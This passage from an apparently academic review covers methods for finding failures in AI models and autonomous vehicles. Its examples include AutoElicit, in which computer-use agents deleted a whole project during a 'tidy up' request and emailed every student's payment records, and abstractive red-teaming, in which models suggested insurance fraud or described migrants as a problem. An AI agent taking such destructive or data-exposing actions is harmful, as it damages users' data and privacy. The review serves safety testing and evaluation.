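$$\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x}_0) = \{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}_B : \text{sim}(\phi(\mathbf{x}), \phi(\mathbf{x}_0)) \ge \tau\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}_B$ is the set of natural, benign prompts, $\phi$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity allowed. The program swaps clauses between promising prompts, replaces single words, and keeps the versions that score best. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, random sampling produced excessive responses at a rate of 18.1%, compared with 67.5% for the search.

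The boundary is less strict in practice than in the formula. When the program ranks prompts, it gives harm a weight of 1 and the penalty for unnatural wording a weight of 0.1, so a slightly odd prompt can outrank a natural one if it causes more harm. However, the program stops early only when it finds a prompt that also passes as natural.

### Small changes to ordinary computer tasks

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. It can do damage directly, whereas a harmful reply does damage only if someone acts on it. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AutoElicit to search for instructions that lead these agents to cause harm by accident.

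They define an unintended behaviour as unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user wanted, "emerging inadvertently from benign instruction and environment contexts without adversarial manipulation". Unsafe means that the agent exposes private data, corrupts data or systems, or makes them unavailable. The agent also has to work towards the harmful outcome deliberately, so clicking "Delete" while trying to click "Save" doesn't count. To tell the difference, they read the agent's written reasoning where there is any, though they acknowledge that it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

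AutoElicit starts from benign tasks in OSWorld, a standard collection of tests for computer-use agents. In one, the agent has to send a project's latest changes to a shared repository. AutoElicit first records what is on the screen and how an agent normally does the task. A language model then proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during the task and a small change to the instruction that makes the harm more likely. The change can leave out a detail or give the agent more discretion. For the repository task, the change added a request to clean up untracked files (files that the version-control software does not yet manage) so that the project would be ready for release.

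Three other language models score each proposal from 0 to 100 on several criteria, and a majority vote decides whether to keep it. They check that the instruction

- has a plausible safe reading,
- sounds like something a user would write,
- fits what is actually on the computer,
- keeps the goal of the original task,
- could believably lead to real harm if the agent misreads it, and
- does not mention that harm.

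An instruction to delete the whole project would fail because it is an explicit request for the harm. This stage produced 361 seeds from 66 tasks for about $225. Each seed pairs a possible harm with a first version of the changed instruction.

The target agent then carries out the instruction on a virtual computer. One model summarises the run and another judges whether the agent caused harm. If the agent did not, a refinement model reads the record of failed attempts, identifies what kept the agent from causing harm, and rewrites the instruction. The three judges must approve the new wording before the agent tries it. The cycle ends when the agent causes harm, after ten runs, or when the program can't find an acceptable wording.

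In the repository task, the project had no saved history, so every file counted as untracked. The agent recognised this, deleted all the files and sent an empty update. In another task, a user wanted to email a reminder to students who had not paid their tuition. The changed instruction asked the agent to include any supporting finance documents for context, and the agent attached a record of every student's payment status.

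The main experiment tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5 refining the instructions. AutoElicit elicited harm on 72.5% of the 109 seeds for tasks that use the operating system's basic tools, and on 60.8% of the 194 seeds for tasks that span several applications. The evaluator rated the harm as high or critical for about one seed in ten. The larger Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm on 85.0% of 60 seeds from the first group and 86.7% of 60 from the second, but the team had not checked those tasks for failures that occur without any rewording.

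For Haiku, they had kept only tasks in which the agent caused no harm in five runs of the original instruction. Five runs are a weak check on a single task, because a task that goes wrong one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing and might then go wrong during the search even if the new wording had no effect. But 58 of the 66 tasks passed, about 19 more than expected if every task went wrong one time in ten. The rewording therefore probably explains most of the difference.

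Three researchers reviewed 166 runs in which the program had reported harm, and at least two of them confirmed the harm in 79.5% of the runs. All three agreed on only about 70%, which suggests that people also find it hard to tell what a user intended. For Haiku alone, the confirmed share was 76.8%. If that share applied to all of Haiku's reported failures, the success rates above would fall to roughly 56% and 47%. In about a third of the rejected runs, at least one reviewer objected to the instruction itself, so some wordings that the judges had approved were unrealistic, not benign, or too close to a request for the harm.

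The team then gave 117 confirmed instructions, 50 from Haiku and 67 from Opus, to seven other agents. Each agent ran each instruction three times, and the team counted a transfer if at least one run was harmful. Transfer rates ranged from 35.0% to 53.8% across the agents. If every instruction were equally likely to cause a harmful run in a given agent, these rates would mean that 13% to 23% of single runs were harmful. The instructions are therefore not specific to one model, though most individual runs by the other agents would still be safe.

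AutoElicit also sorted the successful instructions into groups by wording and type of failure. Vague requests to tidy up, for example, led agents to delete too much. In ISO's terms, each instruction is part of a triggering condition, and the groups help engineers identify the functional insufficiency. Jones and colleagues conclude that the agents do not reliably preserve data or limit the scope of system changes unless the user tells them to.

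### Searching for categories of query

Many people may ask an agent to tidy up a project, but few will use the exact sentence that AutoElicit found. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, therefore search for whole categories of query. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If users send $N$ queries, a category $c$ will produce about

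$$N \cdot p(c) \cdot v(c)$$

failures, where $p(c)$ is the share of queries that fall into the category and $v(c)$ is the share of those that lead to a failure.

The team collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets, using only the first message of each conversation. They used a language model to label each query on ten attributes, such as topic, tone or format, and combined these into categories of one to four attributes. They then trained two smaller models on this data. A category generator produces categories at roughly the rates found in the data, and a query generator writes realistic queries that fit a given category.

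To score a category, the program writes 16 queries, sends them to the target model and averages the scores of the replies. A reward model $r(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})$ scores how badly a reply $\mathbf{y}$ to a query $\mathbf{x}$ violates a principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." There are 12 principles, taken from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. A filter model $f(\mathbf{x})$ scores how innocent the query is, and the program can combine the two:

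$$r_f(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \begin{cases} r(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) & \text{if } f(\mathbf{x}) \ge \tau \\ r_{\min} & \text{if } f(\mathbf{x}) < \tau \end{cases}$$

A query that openly asks for bad behaviour receives the lowest score, $r_{\min}$, whatever the reply. Testers can raise the threshold $\tau$ to move the search away from queries an attacker would write and towards those an ordinary user would write.

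Rahn and colleagues tried two search algorithms. Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to produce high-scoring categories more often. The query generator stays fixed, so the queries keep the style of the public data. Query-Category Iteration keeps a pool of the five queries that drew the worst replies. A language model lists five attributes that these queries share, and the program writes new queries from subsets of those attributes and from random categories. The worst cases go back into the pool, and the cycle repeats.

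For comparison, Rahn and colleagues drew categories at random from the original generator, which they describe as akin to "simulating a deployment". Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target. Higher scores mean worse violations, but they have no natural unit and are comparable only within one principle. On the principle against supporting illegal activity, the highest-scoring category for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini averaged −1.63 with random sampling, 2.13 with Query-Category Iteration and 2.40 with Category-Level RL. Both algorithms beat random sampling in every comparison, across all 12 principles for one model and a few principles for three others. Query-Category Iteration needed fewer queries to find high-scoring categories, while Category-Level RL usually reached somewhat higher scores by the end.

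The team ran these comparisons without the filter, and unfiltered searches often drifted towards queries from people trying to provoke the model. When testing GPT-4.1-Mini on the principle against abusing the user, Category-Level RL found a category with more than ten attributes, including strong profanity in Spanish and explicit instructions to be rude. The scores therefore show that the algorithms find bad replies faster than random sampling when the search may use queries that request them, but not how much faster they find failures that would surprise an ordinary user.

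With the filter on, the team found categories of innocent-looking queries that triggered failures across seven models. GPT-4.1-Mini often listed improvised blades and lockpicks when users asked for prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and faked vehicle identities when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. When asked in Russian for a set number of drawbacks that tourists suffer in Paris, Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29.2% of replies. That rate fell whenever the team changed one attribute, such as the language or the city, so the failure depended on a combination that few testers would think to try.

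Some of the other findings depend on how strictly one reads the principle. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule against claiming a life history when it reminisced about childhood in casual Chinese essays about the Spring Festival, but a user who asks for a casual essay may want that kind of narrator. The filter can check that the request is innocent, but people have to decide whether the reply is a failure.

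### A benign prompt can still be a rare one

All these methods look for the most harmful inputs within a set that their designers call benign:

$$\mathbf{x}^* \in \arg\max_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{benign}}} P(\text{harm} \mid \mathbf{x}).$$

Ordinary users don't choose their words this way. The formula selects prompts by the same kind of rule an attacker would use, but from a different set of allowed prompts. This supports the objection that a search for harmful benign prompts is itself adversarial. On this view, "benign" describes each prompt the search returns, but not how often anyone would send it.

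The details of AutoElicit support the objection. Between 68.8% and 86.2% of its successes came only after the first changed instruction failed and the program rewrote it. The judges also require that a misreading could believably cause harm, a condition users don't check before asking for help. The researchers' vocabulary supports the objection too. Jones and colleagues call their benign prompts "adversarial instructions" in an appendix, and Chen and colleagues report an "attack success rate" for a user they assume has no bad intentions.

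Testers also get different results when they tell a search agent to imitate different people. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes a program that writes test prompts as invented characters. When the characters were expert red-teamers, the success rate was 0.16, about 45% above a baseline without characters. When they were ordinary users, the success rate fell below the baseline, although the prompts were more varied. A prompt in the voice of a stay-at-home mother can still be an attack, because the program keeps the prompts that work.

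The objection limits what testers can infer about how often failures occur, but the failures are still real. If an agent deletes a project after a reasonable request to tidy it, engineers have found a defect, however the request was chosen. The wording may be rare, but the underlying weakness may affect many other requests. AutoElicit's 72.5% is the share of selected seeds for which up to ten attempts produced at least one failure, so testers can't read it as the chance that a user's task will end in harm.

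Rahn and colleagues answer part of the objection by not optimising the queries within a category. If the public data resemble real use, $v(c)$ estimates how often people who send that kind of query will see a failure. But the algorithms do optimise the category, and their score does not include $p(c)$. Suppose one query in 1,000 falls into a broad category and 1% of those fail, while one in 10 million falls into a narrow category and 90% of those fail. Among a billion queries, the broad category causes 10,000 failures and the narrow one 90. A search that compares failure rates within categories would still rank the narrow one higher.

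Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Here the penalty would have favoured categories that are common in the data, but Rahn and colleagues left it out because it made training unstable. They observed that as the score rose, Category-Level RL tended to add attributes, which made the categories more specific and the queries more alike. To find out how common such queries are, testers need a separate estimate, for example from a language model's likelihoods or from recorded traffic.

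### What each space leaves out

Each of Gilmer and colleagues' options, except the unconstrained one, leaves out attacks that another would include. Testers who allow only content-preserving changes to a given picture miss the troll who tries a different picture. Those who require inputs to look genuine miss the thief who is alone with a stolen phone, where nobody else would see a strange input. Those who require a payload, such as an advertisement, miss the saboteur who sends meaningless messages to make a spam filter block legitimate mail. The unconstrained space includes all these attacks, but it is too large for any search to cover. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ possible sequences of twenty words.

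AutoElicit changes the instruction and leaves the computer as OSWorld set it up. The deleted project had no saved history because the original task happened to start that way. Rewording the instruction won't expose a danger that depends on an arrangement of files no OSWorld task contains. Jones and colleagues suggest varying the environment in future work. Their definition also excludes web pages with planted instructions, even though an honest user's agent may well open such pages.

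The rule against mentioning the harm also excludes some ordinary users' requests. A person whose printer won't connect may ask an agent to turn off the firewall without understanding the risk. That request is honest and realistic, but the judges should reject it because it names the dangerous action. They should also reject a clear instruction that goes wrong for a reason nobody foresaw, because they have to find the harm believable before the agent runs. Chen and colleagues' search has a similar limit, because its prompts stay close in meaning to the ones it starts with.

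Abstractive red-teaming covers a much wider range of topics, but only in the first message of a conversation. It can't find a failure that appears only after a nurse has rephrased a question several times. About 85% of its queries come from two public collections of chatbot conversations, whose users may not ask the same questions as patients or hospital staff.

The attributes are also limited because the team told the language models that write them to describe only what is present in a query, not what is absent. In the insulin example, the danger comes from a missing detail, the time of the last dose. The search could still find a category such as "The query asks what to do right now about a child's high blood glucose", and many queries in it would omit that time. But the description would not mention the omission, so engineers would have to work out for themselves why only some of the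 queries were dangerous.

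## How likelihood enters the search when nature supplies the disturbances

If an oncoming car swerves across the centre line a moment before it would have passed, no software can prevent the crash, so a search agent that controls the other traffic can make any self-driving car fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why testers need to know which failures are likely as well as whether one exists. In driving and aviation, a search can almost always reach some failure if the surroundings behave absurdly enough.

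If testers assign the swerve a probability, they can keep it in the search and still rank a crash it causes below one caused by ordinary sensor noise. A rule that shrinks the search space can only allow the swerve or exclude it, and excluding it would leave out something that some drivers do.

Likelihood also affects which repairs are worth making. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent about one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

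### A reward for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues present, looks for the most likely path to a failure. Testers first need a disturbance model, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which states how likely each disturbance $x_t$ is at step $t$ when the simulation is in state $s_t$. They can build it from recorded data or expert knowledge. The method treats disturbances at different steps as independent given the state, so the likelihood of a whole run is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. If $E$ is the set of failure states and the run ends at step $T$, the problem is

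$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad s_T \in E.$$

Lee and colleagues solve it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect the largest possible sum of rewards. They therefore had to turn a product with a condition attached into a sum. Their reward has three parts:

$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

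The bonus $R_E$ rewards the agent for finding a failure. Until it finds one, the miss distance $d$, for example the smallest gap between two aircraft, serves as a penalty that guides the search. The third part of the reward penalises unlikely disturbances.

Adding logarithms works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) = \log \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

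The logarithm is also an increasing function, so the run with the largest sum of log probabilities also has the largest product of probabilities. (This step requires only that the logarithm increases, although Lee and colleagues attribute it to convexity.) Suppose one crash needs three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another needs three with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The second crash has both the larger product (0.018 against 0.010) and the larger sum of natural logarithms (about −4.0 against −4.6).

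The bonus $R_E$ must be large enough for a crash to outscore a likelier run that ends safely. Suppose a crash requires disturbances whose logarithms add up to −60, while an uneventful run scores −20 for its disturbances and −10 for its miss distance. The crash scores higher only if $R_E$ exceeds 30. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gets the same effect by giving failures a reward of zero and subtracting a large constant from every run that ends without one. Both versions reward all failures equally, whether a scrape or a fatal collision, so once the agent has found a crash it can improve its score only by finding a likelier one.

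The search agent stands in for wind, sensor noise and other people's ordinary flying or driving. Lee and colleagues nevertheless call it an adversary, as do Corso and colleagues, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which covers the method for ships, still describes an adversarial agent. Only the log-likelihood term steers the agent toward disturbances that these sources are likely to produce, such as a common gust of wind rather than a freak one.

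In some simulators, testers can't set the disturbances directly. The agent instead picks the seed for the simulator's random-number generator, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. Every disturbance the agent tries is therefore one the disturbance model could have produced by chance. The search differs from random sampling only in that the agent returns to the draws that brought the system closer to failure.

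### Simulated encounters between aircraft

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that watches nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when a collision threatens. The older system is TCAS, and its successor is ACAS X. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system, and reported the results to the development team. They counted a failure, called a near mid-air collision, whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

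The starting positions and speeds for encounters between two aircraft came from a statistical model fitted to radar data from the whole US airspace. The same model supplied the disturbances, which were the pilots' own manoeuvres when they were not following an instruction. Simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The sensors had no noise. The search built a tree of partial runs using 2,000 trials for each encounter, running more of them on promising branches while still exploring others.

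The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted. One pilot then began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft, and reversing the instruction later could not separate them in time. Plain random sampling with the same computing time as the search found no collisions.

The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a way to fail, so it is a poor measure of how often aircraft will nearly collide. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later ACAS X version had a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 out of 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. The starting conditions were also fixed before each search, and the reward did not include their likelihood. Lee and colleagues noted that in one case it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached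 their starting positions.

With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some had a cause that engineers could address. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and followed the same vertical speed, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both systems.

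The team also ran simulations of the two systems side by side to find encounters that one handled and the other did not. They searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded in 28 runs from 10 starting situations. When they reversed the roles, TCAS failed where ACAS X succeeded in 39 runs from 22 starting situations. The comparison favors ACAS X, as do the simulated collision rates, but these counts are weak evidence for the size of the difference because the search selected the runs.

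The 28 runs also showed a trade-off in when ACAS X alerts. It issues fewer unnecessary alerts partly because it waits longer, but waiting longer can be harmful when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. To decide whether it should alert earlier, designers have to weigh how common such encounters are against the extra alerts pilots would receive in other encounters.

### A likely failure is not always what the search finds

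Until recently, most demonstrations of adaptive stress testing on cars used simple academic driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied it to a commercial self-driving truck system from Torc Robotics. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the disturbance is an error in that vehicle's perceived position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the trained agent caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs.

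Those collisions were much less likely than they needed to be. The team also tried a diffusion model, which learns to generate samples resembling its training data, and repeatedly retrained it on the noise patterns that had brought the truck closest to a crash. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its runs had an average log-likelihood of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Its failures were also more varied than those of the agent, which tended to settle on one pattern.

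The size of the failure incentive probably accounts for part of the gap. In the team's tests, a penalty of 10,000 for runs without a collision produced collisions in 96% of runs, with an average log-likelihood of −5,360. With a penalty of 1,000, the share fell to 72% and the log-likelihood rose to −2,124. When the penalty is large, the agent can earn most of its reward by causing any collision, however unlikely. The most likely failure is the formula's optimal solution, but limited training may not reach it.

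Even a perfect search would not determine the overall risk. Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure can be more likely than the most likely one. The sum of their probabilities can still be much larger. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in 100 million, and a thousand others are each half as likely, the total is about one in 200,000.

### Importance sampling

To estimate that total, testers could draw runs from $p$ and count the failures. With a true failure rate $P$ and $N$ runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $P$, is

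$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{N P}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}}.$$

If the true failure rate is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. About 100 of those runs would produce a failure, so almost all the computing time goes into runs that don't.

Importance sampling instead draws runs from a proposal distribution, $q$, and gives each failure a weight, the ratio of its likelihood under $p$ to its likelihood under $q$:

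$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\, \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}_i) \notin \psi\}, \qquad w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i \sim q.$$

If the true failure probability is one in a million, and half of all runs fail under an ideal proposal that gives every failure the same weight, that weight must be $0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002$. If 50 of 100 runs fail, the estimate is $0.5 \times 0.000002$, exactly one in a million. If 55 fail, it is 1.1 in a million. The relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so 100 runs are enough to bring it down to 10%. Plain sampling would need a million times as many.

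A still better proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their likelihood under $p$. Its estimate would have no random error. Practical methods can only approximate it, because constructing it would require knowing where all the failures are and how probable they are in total, which is what testers set out to learn.

A poor approximation can produce a wrong estimate that looks reliable. Suppose a system fails once in a million runs, with 60% of failures caused by sensor noise and 40% by a rare sequence of manoeuvres. If the proposal never produces those manoeuvres, the estimate settles at 0.6 in a million, and more runs make the testers more confident in it. If the proposal produces them once in 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will usually miss them too. In the 1% of tests that include one, that single run has a weight of 0.004 and raises the estimate to about 40 times the true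 rate.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) encountered the first of these problems in a simulated pendulum that could fall to either side. An older method learned a proposal that pushed the pendulum only one way, and its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low. Their own method chooses each disturbance according to the current state, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning. Across four systems, including a car at a crosswalk and an F-16's ground-avoidance system, the new method's average error with 50,000 runs was between 6% and 18%, compared with between 28% and 81% for plain sampling with as many runs.

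### Changing one driver's behaviour at a time

Road traffic is harder, because every nearby driver makes a new choice every second. If testers altered all those choices, each run's weight would be the product of hundreds of ratios per mile, and a few runs with enormous weights could dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues avoid this by altering only the choices that matter for a crash (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, 2021).

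The search starts from a simulation of normal highway traffic, in which each vehicle makes each manoeuvre as often as drivers did in recordings from Michigan. At each one-second step, the program calculates two numbers for every manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make: how often drivers choose it in that situation, and how likely it is to cause a crash with the car under test. It multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the critical one. If no vehicle poses a danger, traffic continues as normal.

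For the critical vehicle, the program draws a manoeuvre $u$ from a mixture:

$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, P(u \mid s) + (1 - \varepsilon)\, \frac{V(u \mid s)}{\sum_{u'} V(u' \mid s)}.$$

Here $P(u \mid s)$ is the normal frequency of the manoeuvre, and $V(u \mid s)$ is that frequency multiplied by the crash probability. As long as $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the program can produce every manoeuvre that occurs in normal traffic, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

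Suppose a driver cuts in front of the car once in 1,000 such situations, and cutting in is the only dangerous option. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the simulated driver cuts in about half the time, so a crash that follows counts as roughly 0.002 of a crash. If the driver stays in lane instead, the run gets a weight of 2 for that moment, because staying in lane is twice as common in normal traffic as in the test.

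Feng and colleagues tried the program on two simulated self-driving cars over 400-metre stretches. It changed 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. To reach the same precision as testing in normal traffic, it needed about 500 times fewer tests for one car and about 6,000 times fewer for the other. The second car crashed in 4.6% of tests in the altered traffic. After reweighting, its crash rate agreed with the rate in normal traffic, which works out at about 1.6 crashes in 10 million tests.

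The program treats the tested car as a black box, so it has to guess how likely a manoeuvre is to cause a crash. It does this with a surrogate, a simpler driving model that stands in for the car in the calculation. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) warn that a large difference between the surrogate and the real car can make the estimate much less efficient. They use the test results to correct for the difference afterwards, which cut the number of tests by roughly another factor of ten in their simulations.

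In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. They simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, including its junctions and roundabouts. Standard traffic models contain no crashes, so the team gave each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking other vehicles, signs or traffic lights. They tuned these lapses to five years of Michigan crash records. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the types and locations of crashes also matched well.

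In about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. Some crashes happened in roundabouts, where the car had the right of way and did not slow down for aggressively merging drivers. Simulation without reweighting could have measured this rate too, since the car crashes about once every 330 miles. Reweighting matters more for a car as safe as a human driver, which would have to drive more than 30 million miles in normal traffic to have 100 crashes.

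The same assessment also tested Autoware.Universe on 14 standard scenarios. Liu and colleagues excluded unavoidable crashes without using a prior, by leaving out any case that required harder braking than the human drivers in their data had used. The software passed 6 of the 14 scenarios and hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 26 of 33 cases. These results identify situations that the software handles badly, but only the traffic simulation estimates their rate.

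Neither traffic simulation covers failures of perception. Feng and colleagues used data from dry roads in daylight and did not vary the weather. Liu and colleagues fed the exact positions of other vehicles to the software, bypassing its cameras and other sensors. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian against low sun would therefore get the same estimated crash rate as one that succeeds.

### When the disturbance model is wrong

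Lee and colleagues found some near mid-air collisions in which a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. They concluded that pilots do this even more rarely in reality than their model predicted. The simulator left out the effect of the traffic alert that real pilots receive well before the first instruction to climb or descend. The search treated these failures as likely partly because the model overestimated how often pilots behave this way.

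Experts may recognise an implausible dive, but they are less likely to notice a mistake in the tail of a distribution, the part that covers rare, extreme values. Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead three times before it must brake. It crashes if the last reading is at least 5 metres too long, or if all three are at least 2 metres too long. Engineers have recorded the sensor's errors, and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre fits them well.

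Under that distribution, a reading is at least 2 metres too long about 2.3% of the time, and three independent readings in a row are all that far off about 12 times in a million. A single error of 5 metres or more occurs 0.29 times in a million. The run of moderate errors is about 40 times as likely, so it ranks first.

Now suppose a reflection also makes one reading in 10,000 at least 5 metres too long. The middle of the distribution hardly changes, but the single large error now causes about 100 crashes per million, eight times as many as the next most common cause. The total failure rate is about nine times higher. Engineers who had recorded 1,000 readings would have had a 90% chance of seeing no such error, so they could easily have chosen the wrong model.

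The ranking reverses again if errors persist. When fog or a misaligned sensor makes one reading too long, the next is likely to be too long as well. If an error lasts for all three readings, the moderate errors cause a crash about 2.3% of the time.

| Disturbance model | One large error, per million | Three moderate errors, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent errors | 0.29 | 12 |
| With a glitch in one reading in 10,000 | 100 | 12 |
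| With glitches, and errors that last for all three readings | 100 | 23,000 |

The car and its software are the same in every row. A team that trusted the first row might average several readings to smooth out moderate errors, while a team that trusted the second would need a filter that rejects sudden jumps. Averaging would not reduce the persistent errors in the third row.

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, prove a more general result about the probability that a sum of many independent inputs becomes unusually large. If the inputs have light tails, as in a normal distribution, the sum usually becomes large through many small shifts, and an estimate can be reasonably accurate without the most extreme values. With heavy tails, the usual cause is a single very large input, so cutting off the tail too early removes almost all of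 the probability that testers want to estimate. Data are scarcest in the tail, and in the heavy-tailed cases the bootstrap, a standard method for computing error bars, greatly understated the uncertainty.

Importance sampling can't correct an error in the assumed model $p$, because the weights are computed from $p$. With more runs, the estimate comes closer to the failure rate under $p$, even if $p$ is wrong. If the sensor model were wrong, the 100 runs in the ideal example would give a precise failure rate for a sensor that behaves differently from the real one.

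Warner and colleagues try to avoid the problem by taking $p$ from an accuracy requirement instead of modelling a real sensor. The standard deviation grows with distance and reaches about 2 metres at 50 metres. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation indicates. But a limit on the standard deviation only weakly limits the tail. In the three-reading example, a sensor with ordinary errors of 0.9 metres and a 5-metre glitch in one reading in 10,000 has a smaller overall standard deviation than the 1-metre sensor, yet makes hundreds of times as many large errors. The requirement would also have to limit how often extreme errors occur and how long they last.

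A simulator can be wrong even when the disturbance model is right. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, addresses the problem that failures in a simulator often don't occur in the real system. Its method combines many simulations with a few tests of the target system, and uses the differences between their results to predict where the target will fail. It favours realistic situations but also spreads the tests over different kinds of failure. In tests on self-driving, robotic manipulation and a four-legged robot that had to keep to a set speed, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

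## How to estimate what ordinary users will send

Lee and colleagues could fit a model of pilots' manoeuvres to radar data because a few numbers, such as a climb rate, can describe a manoeuvre, and many recorded flights contain similar manoeuvres. People rarely send a chatbot the same message word for word, so testers can't build a prior over messages by counting them. They can instead use the probability that a language model assigns to a text, or a sample of real conversations.

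### A language model's own probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. It can also score a text that someone else wrote. If a text $x$ has $L$ tokens and follows an earlier text $s$, its perplexity under a model $M$ is

$$\text{PPL}_M(x \mid s) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\log p_M(x \mid s)\Big).$$

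A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, used this score to carry the adaptive stress testing reward over to text. Their search agent is a language model that adds a passage $x$ to the text so far, and the tested model continues with $y$. The agent's reward is

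$$R = \alpha\, u(y) + \zeta\, u(x, y) + \gamma\, \frac{\log p_M(x \mid s)}{L}.$$

Here $u$ is the probability that a text is unsafe, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The first term scores the tested model's continuation. It replaces both the failure bonus and the miss distance in the original reward, because a continuation that is only somewhat unsafe earns part of the score. The second term scores the passage and the continuation together, to catch pairs that are unsafe only in combination. It can also reward the agent for writing something unsafe itself, so the failure rate of the continuation alone is more informative. The third term, the negative logarithm of the perplexity, replaces the disturbances' log-likelihood, so a surprising passage lowers the agent's reward.

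The third term differs from the original in two ways: it uses the tested model, $M$, as the prior over that model's own inputs, and it divides by the length. A 10-token passage with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of about $10^{-13}$, while a 50-token passage with a perplexity of 12 has a probability of about $10^{-54}$. Because of the division, the third term favours the second passage, although the model is far less likely to write it. Without the division, however, the agent could score better simply by writing very little.

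Hardy and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters that had been trained to continue text but not yet to act as chat assistants. Each run began with a harmless text from Reddit. Then, in each of three rounds, the agent added a passage and the tested model continued the text. During training, the agent wrote two alternative passages at each step, and the program adjusted the agent to make the higher-reward passage more likely. In the main experiment, the agent and the tested model both started as copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

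| Source of the added passages | Typical perplexity | Unsafe continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter, with $\gamma = 0.25$ | 39 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to draw toxic text | 34 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, which trains an attacker on its own successes | 83 | 5.7% |
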